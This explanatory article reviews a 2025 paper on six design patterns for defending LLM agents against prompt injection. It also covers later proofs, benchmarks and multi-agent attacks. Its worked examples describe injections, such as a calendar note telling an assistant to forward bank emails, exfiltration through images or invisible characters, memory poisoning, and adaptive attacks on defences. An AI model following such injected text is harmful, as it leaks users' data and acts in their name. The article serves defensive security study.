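# Six design patterns for securing AI agents against prompt injection: the 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues

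## The problem of prompt injection and the paper's answer

Luca Beurer-Kellner and thirteen co-authors posted *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* in June 2025. The paper addresses prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads while working can take control of what the agent does next. The authors doubt that anyone can remove this weakness from today's language models. They propose designing the software around the model so that a hijacked model can do little harm, and they describe six design patterns for doing so.

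An agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to tools. The model itself only produces text, so ordinary software scans that text for tool calls, which are requests in an agreed format to run a particular tool with particular arguments. For example, an assistant with access to email might issue a call to search the inbox for the word "invoice". The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, where they influence the next call. This loop repeats until the task is done.

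Strangers write much of the text that an agent's tools return. Untrusted data is any text that an attacker may have written, such as a web page, an incoming email or a product review. The model receives it in the same stream as the user's request and the developer's instructions, and current models have no hard barrier between instructions and data. A model learns in training which passages to treat as instructions, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

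Suppose an assistant can read its owner's calendar and search and send email. A stranger sends the owner a meeting invitation, and the calendar software files it automatically. The stranger has added a note to the assistant below a plausible agenda, telling it to find recent messages about the owner's bank account and forward them to an outside address. The next morning, the owner asks what is on the calendar that day. The assistant calls the calendar tool, which returns the invitation along with the other entries, and the model treats the note as part of its task. It calls the search tool and then the send tool. The owner's permissions cover both calls, so no access control stops them. The owner sees an ordinary list of meetings.

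A prompt injection is text that reaches the model and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the term "prompt injection" broadly, and who counts as the attacker depends on the application. The user of an email and calendar assistant has nothing to gain by attacking it, so the danger comes from outsiders, who can reach the assistant by sending a message or an invitation. They might want it to leak information, to ask a colleague in the owner's name to approve something sensitive, or to delete a warning before the owner reads it. A furniture shop's customer service chatbot consults documents that the company wrote, so the main risk is what customers type, including text that somebody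 else has tricked them into pasting.

### Three levels of defence

The authors sort defences by where they act: in the model, through the user, or in the system around the model.

Developers can defend the model itself by writing warnings into the prompt, marking untrusted passages with special markers, or training the model to put instructions from the developer and user above anything that arrives through a tool. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call these defenses heuristic because they make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. Training, for example, teaches a model to resist attacks like those in its training examples, but an attacker can search for one that resembles none of them.

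Detectors have the same problem. A detector is a separate classifier that screens text on its way into or out of the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It is usually a trained model too, so an attacker can look for inputs that it misclassifies. Its operators also have to choose between missing attacks and blocking honest requests. In the furniture chatbot example, a classifier that must pass or reject each message as a whole can let through a message that mixes a question about sofas with something unrelated, because part of the message is on topic.

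Defence through the user mostly means that a person must confirm an action before the agent sends, deletes or buys anything. The authors think this is tolerable for the email assistant, at least on a desktop screen, because the user asked for the email and can glance over it. Reviewing a draft by voice on a smartwatch is harder. Even a careful reader may miss data that an attacker has caused the assistant to encode in invisible characters. Confirmation works less well for an agent that runs commands on a computer, since many users cannot judge the commands, and a coding agent that stops for approval at each sensitive step is much less useful. The authors also warn, citing research on human attention, that people tire of such prompts and stop reading them.

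At the system level, developers limit what the agent can do, regardless of what the model outputs. Some of these limits are long-standing security practice: an agent should have no more access than its user, preferably less, and the code it writes should run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with few connections to the outside. The calendar example shows that these measures are not enough, because the hijacked assistant stayed within its owner's permissions while acting for somebody else. A system-level defence against injection therefore also has to control how untrusted text can influence the use of legitimate permissions. The six patterns are defences of this kind.

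### Model-level resistance in late 2026

The paper dates from mid-2025, and models have become much harder to hijack since then. Whether the word "heuristic" still fits depends on the kind of test.

A fixed test replays a stored collection of attacks. In November 2025, attackers had a 33.6% chance of breaking Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Its competitors did worse. Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark contains 1,804 attacks, drawn from public competitions and selected because they worked across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, puts the chance of a successful attack within fifteen attempts at 1.0%. The best model from another company had a rate of 9.2%, and most were between 24% and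 53%. The two benchmarks use different attacks, so their results are not exactly comparable, but the success rate has clearly fallen.

In an adaptive test, the attacker adjusts to the defence, as a real attacker would. In *The attacker moves second*, Milad Nasr and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to each of twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). They broke all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%, although most of the original publications had reported rates near zero. A defence that stops known attacks may therefore fail against new ones. The work appeared in October 2025, four months after the design patterns paper, and is the best evidence for that paper's criticism of heuristic defences.

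Anthropic cites this work as a warning against static benchmarks and reports an adaptive test of its own model. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. The attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic's injection probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, but the share of successful attempts fell from about 57% to 13%.

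Anthropic calls the set-up behind these figures deliberately permissive, since real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and repeated failures may expose them. All the successful attacks in the run without probes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a separate safety classifier diverts requests that look like hacking. This safeguard against hacking had opened a way in for prompt injection. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests and followed the injected instruction in none, but the classifier had chosen which requests reached it, so the result may not hold for the diverted ones. The distinction between the models matters little to users, because the product includes both.

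The newer model's record also does not extend to other models in its family. The same attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 5 at least once in every scenario, with the probes on or off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed on 22 September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on each injection test reported.

Fable 5.1 was Anthropic's most capable public model in September, and the company announced a successor on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A newer model may well lower the attack success rate again, but some attacks would still succeed, and an attacker can send one message to a great many inboxes at almost no cost. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A 1% success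 rate within fifteen attempts is probably good enough for an agent that handles a shopping list. It is harder to accept for an agent that can move money, where a guarantee that does not depend on the model's judgement would be worth having.

### The rule, and why it excludes general-purpose agents

The paper's central rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger consequential actions, meaning actions with harmful side effects on the system or its surroundings.

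The words "because of it" mean that the calendar assistant may still send an email after reading the stranger's invitation, provided that the user's request already called for one. The invitation must not be able to trigger another. Developers can ensure this by fixing the list of actions before any untrusted text arrives, or by giving the text to a model that has no tools. The six patterns are variations on these arrangements. All of them assume that the injection may work, so their protection does not depend on estimating how often the model will be fooled.

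Some consequential actions are easy to overlook. The authors reject letting the email assistant write freely to people inside the same company. This would prevent a leak, but an attacker could still use the assistant to send a colleague a forged request to approve a payment or ignore an alert. Displaying an answer can also have consequences. Some chat interfaces load images automatically, so a reply that points to an image on an attacker's server can carry private data out in the request for the image. A developer who applies the rule has to check each of the application's outputs for what an attacker could do with it.

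That is hard to do for a general-purpose agent, which is useful largely because it can read something unexpected and change course. An agent asked to get a piece of software running might find the installation guide on a website, follow the steps, meet an error, look it up and try what a forum post suggests. At each step, untrusted text determines the next action, which the rule forbids. Enforcing the rule would take away much of the agent's ability to do such work, but without it the outcome depends on the model's ability to tell a helpful forum post from a malicious one. The authors conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences both rely on the current kind of language model.

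Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that the useful agents people can secure today are those built for one application. The developers of such an agent know roughly what users will ask for and which tools the work requires. They can often tell in advance which decisions never need to depend on text written by strangers. For the email assistant, the authors think it very unlikely that the choice and order of actions should depend on the contents of incoming mail. If they are right, the user loses little when incoming mail can't influence that choice.

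The judgement is sensible for "tell my regular collaborators that I am away next week". It looks less safe for "deal with whatever my manager has asked for in today's emails", where the incoming text is supposed to set the task. People want assistants to handle the second kind of request too, and narrowing the application means refusing some of them. The authors openly accept this loss of usefulness. Its size depends on the pattern and the work, and they do not measure it.

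### What kind of document it is

The fourteen authors come from IBM, Invariant Labs, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. They posted the first version on 10 June 2025 and a revision on 27 June. They describe the problem and existing defences, present the six patterns, and then work through ten case studies. Besides the email assistant and the shop chatbot, these include an agent that queries databases, a tool for screening job applications, a chatbot that answers questions from medication leaflets, and a software engineering agent.

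Each case study describes what the agent does and who might attack it, then goes through several possible designs, usually starting with an unprotected one. For most designs, the authors comment briefly on security and on utility (how much legitimate work the agent can still do), using descriptions rather than numerical scores. An assistant with free use of a computer's command line "can, in principle, solve all the tasks" but has a huge attack surface, while a stricter design is "trivially immune" but loses much of the model's flexibility. The authors do not report building these agents and attacking them, and they state no theorem. The case studies are best read as worked examples by experienced security engineers, which help readers learn how to reason about a design but don't show how often it would fail in practice.

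The paper closes by recommending that developers and decision-makers prioritize application-specific agents that follow secure patterns and have clearly defined trust boundaries, which separate the data the system may rely on from the data it may not. It also recommends combining patterns, since no single one is likely to suffice for every threat and use.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are inconsistent about how much protection the patterns provide. In the abstract they offer patterns with "provable resistance to prompt injection", but in the introduction they write that the patterns "significantly mitigate" the risk. The second, much weaker phrase describes the paper as a whole better. "Provable" is fair for some designs, where resistance follows from the construction because a model that never receives the attacker's text cannot follow instructions in it. Other researchers later supplied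 formal proofs and benchmarks. But several of the paper's own case studies record damage that remains possible after the pattern is in place. In the email study, an assistant with a fixed plan will not start sending messages that nobody asked for, but a hostile email can still change the wording of the reply the user requested.

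## How the six patterns work

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unrequested actions from tampering with requested ones. An agent has control-flow integrity if untrusted data cannot change which tools the agent calls, in what order or under what conditional logic. A data-flow attack changes none of these but corrupts the values the agent uses, such as the text of an email or the answer to a yes-or-no check. Most of the six patterns protect the control flow. The patterns differ more in how much of the data flow they leave open to attack.

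### Action-selector

In the strictest pattern, the model only translates the user's request into one or more actions from a list that the developers wrote in advance. Ordinary software carries out the actions, and their results never go back to the model. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a list of three actions: retrieving a link to the customer's last order, directing the customer to the password settings, and directing the customer to the payment settings. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill in.

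Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, points out that such an agent can do little with outside information. It can send the user to a web page but cannot read the page for them, and it cannot look at the result of one action before choosing the next.

In return, instructions hidden in emails, web pages or database records have no effect, because the model never receives them. It does receive the user's own words, so a customer who pastes in a malicious prompt may trigger the wrong entry on the list, but cannot trigger an action outside it. Developers must therefore ensure that every entry is harmless even when triggered at the wrong moment, and check whatever the model writes into a template's blanks.

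### Plan-then-execute

An agent built on this pattern may read the results of its tool calls, but only after committing to a list of calls. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". Before reading any data, the assistant plans two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank. After the first call, it reads the calendar entries and writes the body.

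Suppose one of those entries is the stranger's invitation from the earlier example, with its note about forwarding bank emails. The plan contains no inbox search and no second email, so neither happens. The stranger cannot redirect the schedule either, because the plan fixed John Doe's address before the model read the calendar. But the plan left the body of the email blank, so the note can make the model write anything there, including a false schedule or a request in the owner's name.

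The recipient is safe here only because the plan names one. If the user wants to notify "my regular collaborators" of a holiday, the assistant first has to work out who they are from recent meetings and emails. The plan can then specify only that the email goes to whomever that search finds, and an attacker who can influence the results may be able to add an address. Search terms are exposed in the same way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that if the user is replying to an attacker's email, a hidden instruction could make the assistant look up additional sensitive information and encode it invisibly in the reply. Every argument that a plan leaves open therefore needs checking, as well as the tools it uses.

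Software outside the model also has to enforce the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that looks up its owner's account number, reads an email and displays a summary. The plan includes no web request, but the model still has a tool for fetching web pages. The email tells the model to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number attached, and it does. The software could prevent this by withdrawing the tool as soon as the assistant reads untrusted text.

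### Map-reduce

Plan-then-execute lets an attacker's text flow into later tool calls. Map-reduce narrows that flow by having an isolated model process each piece of data. The pattern is named after a method in distributed computing, where many machines each process one piece of the data (the map step) and a further step combines their results (the reduce step).

The paper's example is an agent that has to find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounting department. If one model read all the files, an instruction planted in any of them could make it open other documents and send those to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file. It has no dangerous tools and returns only a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. The reduce step collects the files marked yes and emails them.

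A malicious file can still make its own reader answer yes, which sends the file to the accounting department, but an attacker could do the same by using an invoice instead. The file cannot change the answer for any other file, because no other reader sees it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer two ways to build the reduce step. It can be ordinary code that tolerates tampering with individual inputs, or a model with tools if software first checks that every answer has the required form, such as a number. In the invoice example, they choose a model to write and send the email. That model must not read the matching files, since their text would bring the injection back. Even the file names are a risk if an attacker could have chosen them, so a careful developer would let the model refer to files by number and have ordinary software attach them.

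### Dual LLM

Map-reduce is a special case of a more general design that Willison (2023) proposed in the post *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before the paper. The design divides an assistant between two models. The privileged LLM receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted data. The quarantined LLM reads untrusted data and has no tools. Willison advises assuming that it may "go rogue at any moment". The orchestrator, which Willison calls the controller, is ordinary software that sits between the models, runs the tools and passes values around.

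Willison illustrates the design with a user who wants a summary of the latest email. The orchestrator passes this request to the privileged LLM, which outputs a command to fetch the email and store it as $VAR1. The orchestrator does so without showing the text to the privileged LLM. The privileged LLM then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The orchestrator replaces the name with the actual email, sends it to the quarantined LLM and stores the summary as $VAR2, telling the privileged LLM only that the summary is ready. The privileged LLM then writes a reply containing the name $VAR2, and the orchestrator fills in the summary when it displays the reply. An instruction hidden in the email can therefore reach the quarantined LLM, which has no tools, and perhaps the user's screen, but not the privileged LLM, which can take actions.

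The privileged LLM can also use variables as arguments. For example, it can have an email sent to an address stored in a variable without seeing the address. Because it reads nothing untrusted, it can keep choosing actions one at a time, whereas a plan-then-execute agent has to choose them all at the start.

Sometimes the privileged LLM needs to know an answer, for example whether an email is a complaint. Willison allows this if the answer must come from a fixed set of categories and software verifies that it does. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) put the limit on what an attacker can convey by choosing among *n* categories at log₂ *n* bits. With eight categories the limit is three bits, which is enough to select the wrong category but far too little to write an instruction.

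The safety of looser formats is harder to judge. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest reducing untrusted documentation to a formal list of the functions it describes, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. Willison wonders whether even that is safe. His counterexample is "run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance", a 29-character name alluding to a command that deletes files.

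An attacker can still make an answer wrong, according to Dongol's summary. An injection cannot add a tool call, but a wrong answer in a planned call may be bad enough. In one of Dongol's examples, the quarantined LLM receives the owner's private notes together with an attacker's email and drafts a reply, which the agent then sends. The injection makes the LLM copy the notes into the reply, so the agent sends them out using only planned calls. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the quarantined LLM no more private data than the task needs.

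The developers of CaMeL, a system by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, found a similar weakness in Willison's design. Willison (2025) recounts their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The quarantined LLM extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has planted instructions there, the LLM may return the attacker's address instead, and the orchestrator will send the document to the attacker.

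In the 2023 post, Willison called the dual LLM design "pretty bad", partly because it makes assistants so complicated to build, and he had never presented it as a full solution. A single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged LLM would undo the protection.

### Code-then-execute

Here the privileged LLM writes a complete program before any untrusted data arrives, and ordinary software runs it. For the John Doe request, the program could look like this:

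```
schedule = calendar.read(today)
message = quarantined_llm("Turn this into a short list", schedule)
email.write(message, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The second line passes the calendar entries to a model without tools, and the third sends whatever that model returns. As with plan-then-execute, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the message but cannot change its recipient or add another call.

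Code-then-execute generalises plan-then-execute, because a program can contain loops and conditions as well as a list of calls. It can, for example, loop over the regular collaborators without the privileged LLM knowing in advance how many there are. Conditions also give an attacker a new way to interfere. If the program branches on the quarantined LLM's answer to a yes-or-no question, an attacker who causes a false answer can make the program take the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker can choose only between branches that the privileged LLM wrote in advance.

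CaMeL implements this pattern and adds a defence against data-flow attacks. The privileged LLM writes its program in a restricted version of Python, and a purpose-built interpreter runs it. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to the program's values to record where each value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). It also tracks which values derive from which others, so an address that the quarantined LLM extracted from an untrusted email is itself untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags and returns "allow" or "deny".

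For Bob's document, the policy for sending email could require a trusted recipient. Bob's address came from the meeting notes, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user to approve it unless the address is already on a list of trusted addresses. John Doe's address passes because the privileged LLM wrote it into the program without having read anything untrusted. The policy can also check whether John Doe may read the owner's calendar. It cannot check whether the schedule is accurate, because the tags record only a text's origin and permitted readers, so the schedule he receives could still include an invented meeting.

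The tags can also block legitimate work. Dongol adds tags of this kind to the example with the private notes, so any reply that the quarantined LLM drafts from the notes counts as private, whatever it contains. The software then blocks legitimate replies as well as the one with the stolen notes.

Conditions are harder to track than copied text. Suppose a program sends the message "1" or "0" depending on the quarantined LLM's answer, and an injection makes that answer depend on the private notes. Both messages are public constants, so they pass a check on their tags, but the recipient still learns something about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tags values according to the conditions they depend on. Garby and colleagues found that this mode misses some dependencies because the interpreter updates a variable's tag only in the branch that runs. If a variable keeps its old value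 because of a secret, it also keeps its public tag. The attacker does not write the program, so they can exploit this only if the privileged LLM produces code with a suitable structure.

The policy check happens when the program reaches a tool call, so a task can fail at its last step, after earlier steps have taken effect. An extension by Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before it runs and, if the program would break a rule, has the privileged LLM repair it.

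The division of labour also helps with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined LLM can be a smaller model, perhaps one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the privileged LLM would then see the user's request but not the emails.

### Context-minimization

In the patterns described so far, the user's request determines what the agent does, so an injection in the request can determine it too. This is the main risk for a shop's chatbot. Context-minimization addresses this risk by removing the request from the model's input once the request is no longer needed.

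In the paper's example, a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a new car and adds instructions meant to get a large discount. The model translates the request into a database query for the latest offers. The software runs the query and deletes the customer's message from the model's input. The model then writes its answer from an input that contains the offers but not the discount instructions. Willison found the description slightly confusing, and understood the main point to be that no text from the original prompt can reappear in the database results.

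The customer can still influence the query, because the model reads the whole message when it writes it. A manipulated query might target other customers' records, so the database has to limit what the chatbot can retrieve. The query or summary that replaces the message also must not contain the injection. For a medical chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that instructions could survive in the model's summary of a patient's symptoms, and they recommend a structured form without free-text answers.

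Deleting the request doesn't stop injections in the retrieved data, so a shop whose database includes customer reviews would need another pattern as well. The answer also becomes less personal, because the model can no longer respond to details the customer mentioned that were left out of the query.

### Best practices for every agent

In an appendix, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing, limited permissions and user confirmation for all agents, regardless of pattern. Inside the sandbox, they recommend giving the agent narrow tools, such as a plain file search instead of the standard "find" command, which can also execute code. They also recommend enforcing strict output formats in software, or at least validating each output and retrying if it fails. They advise having the agent show which data led to an answer or action, but caution that such attribution is hard to make robust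 and that users may ignore it.

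## What the patterns guarantee and what they cost

Each pattern blocks some attacks by limiting what the agent can do. The tradeoff between security and capability varies widely across three case studies by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues.

### The paper's own grades

The file assistant searches and tidies a user's files, for example by finding every tax-related PDF and moving them all into one folder. An attacker may control the contents and names of some files. Under the action-selector pattern, the model never receives a file's name or contents, so no file can inject instructions into it. But the reason for using a model was fuzzy search, such as recognising a tax document whatever its name. This design mostly gives up that ability.

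A fixed plan gives limited protection to an assistant that finds and moves files. Even if the plan allows only the standard commands for these tasks, an injection could make the assistant find sensitive files and put them on a public network drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to give each file to an isolated model that can return only a yes or no, or a category from a fixed list. The assistant can still do fuzzy search, and a malicious file can affect only how it is handled itself, though it may still end up in the wrong folder. The design also doesn't work for tasks that can't be split up file by file.

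In the medical case study, a model is an intermediary between patient and doctor. It summarizes the patient's symptoms, looks for an answer in a trusted database, asks a doctor if it finds none, and explains the diagnosis. The patient is the attacker and might try to make the service appear to give absurd advice. With context-minimization, an injection can still get through in the symptom summary. A doctor would probably notice an obvious attack there, but not one written in invisible characters. Deleting the summary as well protects the explanation, but the explanation then cannot respond to anything the patient said.

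Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the highest rating to the structured symptom form, which "leaves no room for prompt injection in the summary". They expect it to preserve most of the utility if symptoms fit the form. A patient can still enter false symptoms, but could also lie to a human doctor.

Of the three designs, the coding agent's gives up the most useful information and still can't rule out an injection. Its quarantined LLM reduces outside documentation to a formal list of functions, so the agent loses the explanations and example code that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it "unlikely" that an injection would survive the conversion if the format is strict enough.

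### What Dongol proved

These grades are expert judgements. In November 2026, Dongol supplied proofs for a simplified plan-then-execute agent, in which every tool call and every read of untrusted text passes through a software monitor that allows or denies it. Claude models helped generate the proofs, and Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies formal proofs step by step, checked them all.

The first difficulty is defining a leak, because a rule that nothing an attacker receives may depend on the user's private data would forbid an assistant from answering meeting requests with its owner's free times. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Suppose an attacker can send the agent a message and tell from its output which of two possible values the private data has. The agent is relatively secure if, in every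 such case, some message to the reference agent would also let an attacker tell the two values apart.

Under this definition, an injection that obtains the owner's calendar is harmless if a genuine meeting request would also have obtained it. An injection that adds a password reset code to the reply causes a leak, because the reference agent never sends the code.

The main theorem concerns what Dongol calls a fence. At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and it never gives them back. Any plan is then relatively secure, whichever texts the model mistakes for instructions. The theorem assumes that:

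- each injection causes a single tool call, not a whole program;
- the moments at which the model obeys do not depend on private data or on the monitor's responses;
- the attacker sees the content and order of outgoing messages, but learns nothing from their timing or number.

The guarantee also depends on the surrounding software. Every call must pass through the monitor, the attacker must not be able to observe its refusals, and showing the user an answer must have no outside effect, such as loading an image. Nothing untrusted may remain in the model's memory when a new session begins. Dongol models a 2024 attack that violated the last condition, in which a web page made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory and later conversations loaded it. The guarantee holds again if the monitor treats the stored memory as untrusted text.

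For an assistant that reads an email and displays a summary, the restriction removes no functionality. The assistant in the John Doe example, however, could no longer send the schedule, because an injection could also trigger the email tool. The definition of security does not cover this loss of functionality, and as Dongol points out, a monitor that denies every call trivially satisfies it.

User approval can keep such a tool available. However, if the user approves the next use of the email tool, an injected call can use that approval first to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user meant to allow. Approving the exact message prevents anything else from going out, but an attacker who can time the replies may still learn whether the private data matches the approved text.

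Dongol also proved results about the dual LLM agent that drafts replies with access to the owner's private notes. The agent leaks without tags. Tagging makes it secure however the quarantined LLM behaves, but only because the monitor refuses every reply. The tagged agent still leaks if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages or if the plan branches on a tagged answer. The branching result does not cover CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol did not model.

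Honest replies are refused partly because of the plan. In Dongol's example, the honest reply depends only on the email, so the plan doesn't need to pass on the notes. If a task needs private data in the reply, the reply will still be refused unless somebody authorises the disclosure.

The framework covers only leaks. An injection that makes an agent delete a warning or send a colleague a forged request may reveal nothing to the attacker. Dongol leaves such hijacking out of scope, although Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list both actions among the threats to the email assistant. The framework also excludes planning mistakes, tools such as search engines whose reply depends on the query, and agents whose model chooses each call as it goes. Agents of the last kind have no fixed plan, so there is no reference agent to compare them with.

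### When protected agents work together

Dongol also excludes multi-agent systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not hold when one protected agent delegates work to others.

In their demonstration, a coordinating agent could call on a database agent and a notification agent. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 and no data policies. The user asked for a Slack message to Julie summarizing the job applicants, and the database contained an injected instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent and the database agent followed their programs. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats such requests as coming from its user, so the notification agent's privileged LLM read the injected text and wrote a program that also sent the email.

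Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In tests with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agent tasks and injection attacks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the benchmark's attacks seldom exploited the gap between agents, but the demonstration shows that an attacker who targets it can succeed. Multi-CaMeL also lowered utility, though the loss was smaller for more capable models and modest for the strongest.

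### Measured costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the original CaMeL's loss of utility on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. A later test in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) was less favourable. It compared ten defences on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-v4-Flash. An automated attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, knowing only whether earlier attempts had worked. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced utility the most on four of the five models.

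The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement. Most of these five are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, and CaMeL requires a model to write a complete program for data it has not seen. The results of Peters-Gill and colleagues also suggest that stronger models perform better under such constraints.

AgentDojo favours defences that plan ahead. According to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it reads. Their own benchmark, released in February 2026, consists entirely of such tasks. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, combined with injections to make 560 attack cases. For example, a bank may respond to a large transfer by emailing a one-time password, which the agent must find and enter before the payment goes through. The user's request doesn't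 mention a password, so a plan based only on the request has no step for finding or entering one.

Li and colleagues tested CaMeL alongside three other system-level defences. Tool Filter starts by selecting the tools a task seems to need and removes the rest. Progent gives the agent permissions for particular tools and updates those permissions during the task. DRIFT starts with a plan, but its validator can allow departures from it. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

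| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero with newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence. A better planner therefore did not help when the plan had to be complete before the agent read anything.

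The more flexible defences kept some utility and most of the protection. With GPT-4o, DRIFT reduced attack success from 37.8% to 0.8% but also cut completed tasks by nearly half. The same standard attack succeeded only 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no defence, so such a large loss of utility seems hard to justify for that model. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against recent models, and the adaptive tests of later Claude models give good reason not to rely on such a low figure.

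AgentDyn includes only tasks chosen because they require replanning, so these results show how much usefulness agents lose on that kind of work. An assistant that mostly handles predictable requests would lose much less. Some of the researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT, which did best of the four defences, though CaMeL's score of zero follows from its design.

### When the cost is small

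Ma and colleagues sort requests by how much they leave to outside text, which helps explain these differences. A fully specified request, such as "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street", names the action and all its details. The agent can plan it completely in advance, so fixing the plan doesn't prevent the agent from doing anything the user wanted.

A parameter-open request, such as "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt", names the action but leaves the amount and payee to the file. The agent can still settle its plan before reading the file, so an injection cannot add a second payment, but a forged bill can redirect the first one. CaMeL's tags let a policy hold the payment until the user has checked the payee. This interrupts the user, and the bill goes unpaid if they aren't there to answer.

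In an action-open request, such as an instruction to do everything on an online to-do list, the user lets the text the agent reads determine its actions. These requests need protection most. Under AgentDojo's standard attack, GPT-4o-mini without defenses carried out the injected task in 87.5% of action-open cases, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two types of request.

Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for all three types. On many action-open tasks they did so by permitting only read-only tools, which blocked injected payments. The same restriction would also block a payment that the user's own to-do list called for. To allow that payment and still block injected ones, a defence must decide which outside instructions to trust, and if a model makes that decision, an attacker can again try to fool it.

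Developers can turn some open-ended requests into plannable ones by working out in advance what the agent might encounter. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are the hardest test of this approach so far.

### Planning for a screen nobody has seen

A computer-use agent normally takes a screenshot, chooses a click or keystroke, and looks again, so each action depends on untrusted content. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this work by having the privileged LLM write a fixed plan with branches for many possible situations. During the task, a quarantined model that can interpret images answers questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and ordinary software follows the matching branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. The agent left about half of the steps unused in any given run.

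The authors report that the design keeps up to 57% of frontier performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 automatically graded tasks without the defence. When it read the screen for the protected agent, the agent completed 62 of those tasks (57%) within five attempts, but only 31 (28%) with a single attempt.

The single-attempt figure is closer to what a user would experience. Five attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and a failed attempt on a real computer may already have changed something. The undefended agent was also limited to 15 steps per task and scored 37.7% overall, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps. The protected agent therefore kept 57% of a score that the step limit had already lowered.

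For a small model, the separate planner could more than make up for the restrictions. UI-TARS, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored 24.4% by itself and 29.0% as the screen reader in the protected system, although the second score allowed three attempts. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners compared, completing 12 of the 17 tasks. Foerster and colleagues expect utility to rise as planning models improve, which is plausible where a planner can foresee the possible screens. AgentDyn's results for CaMeL show that a planner cannot always do so.

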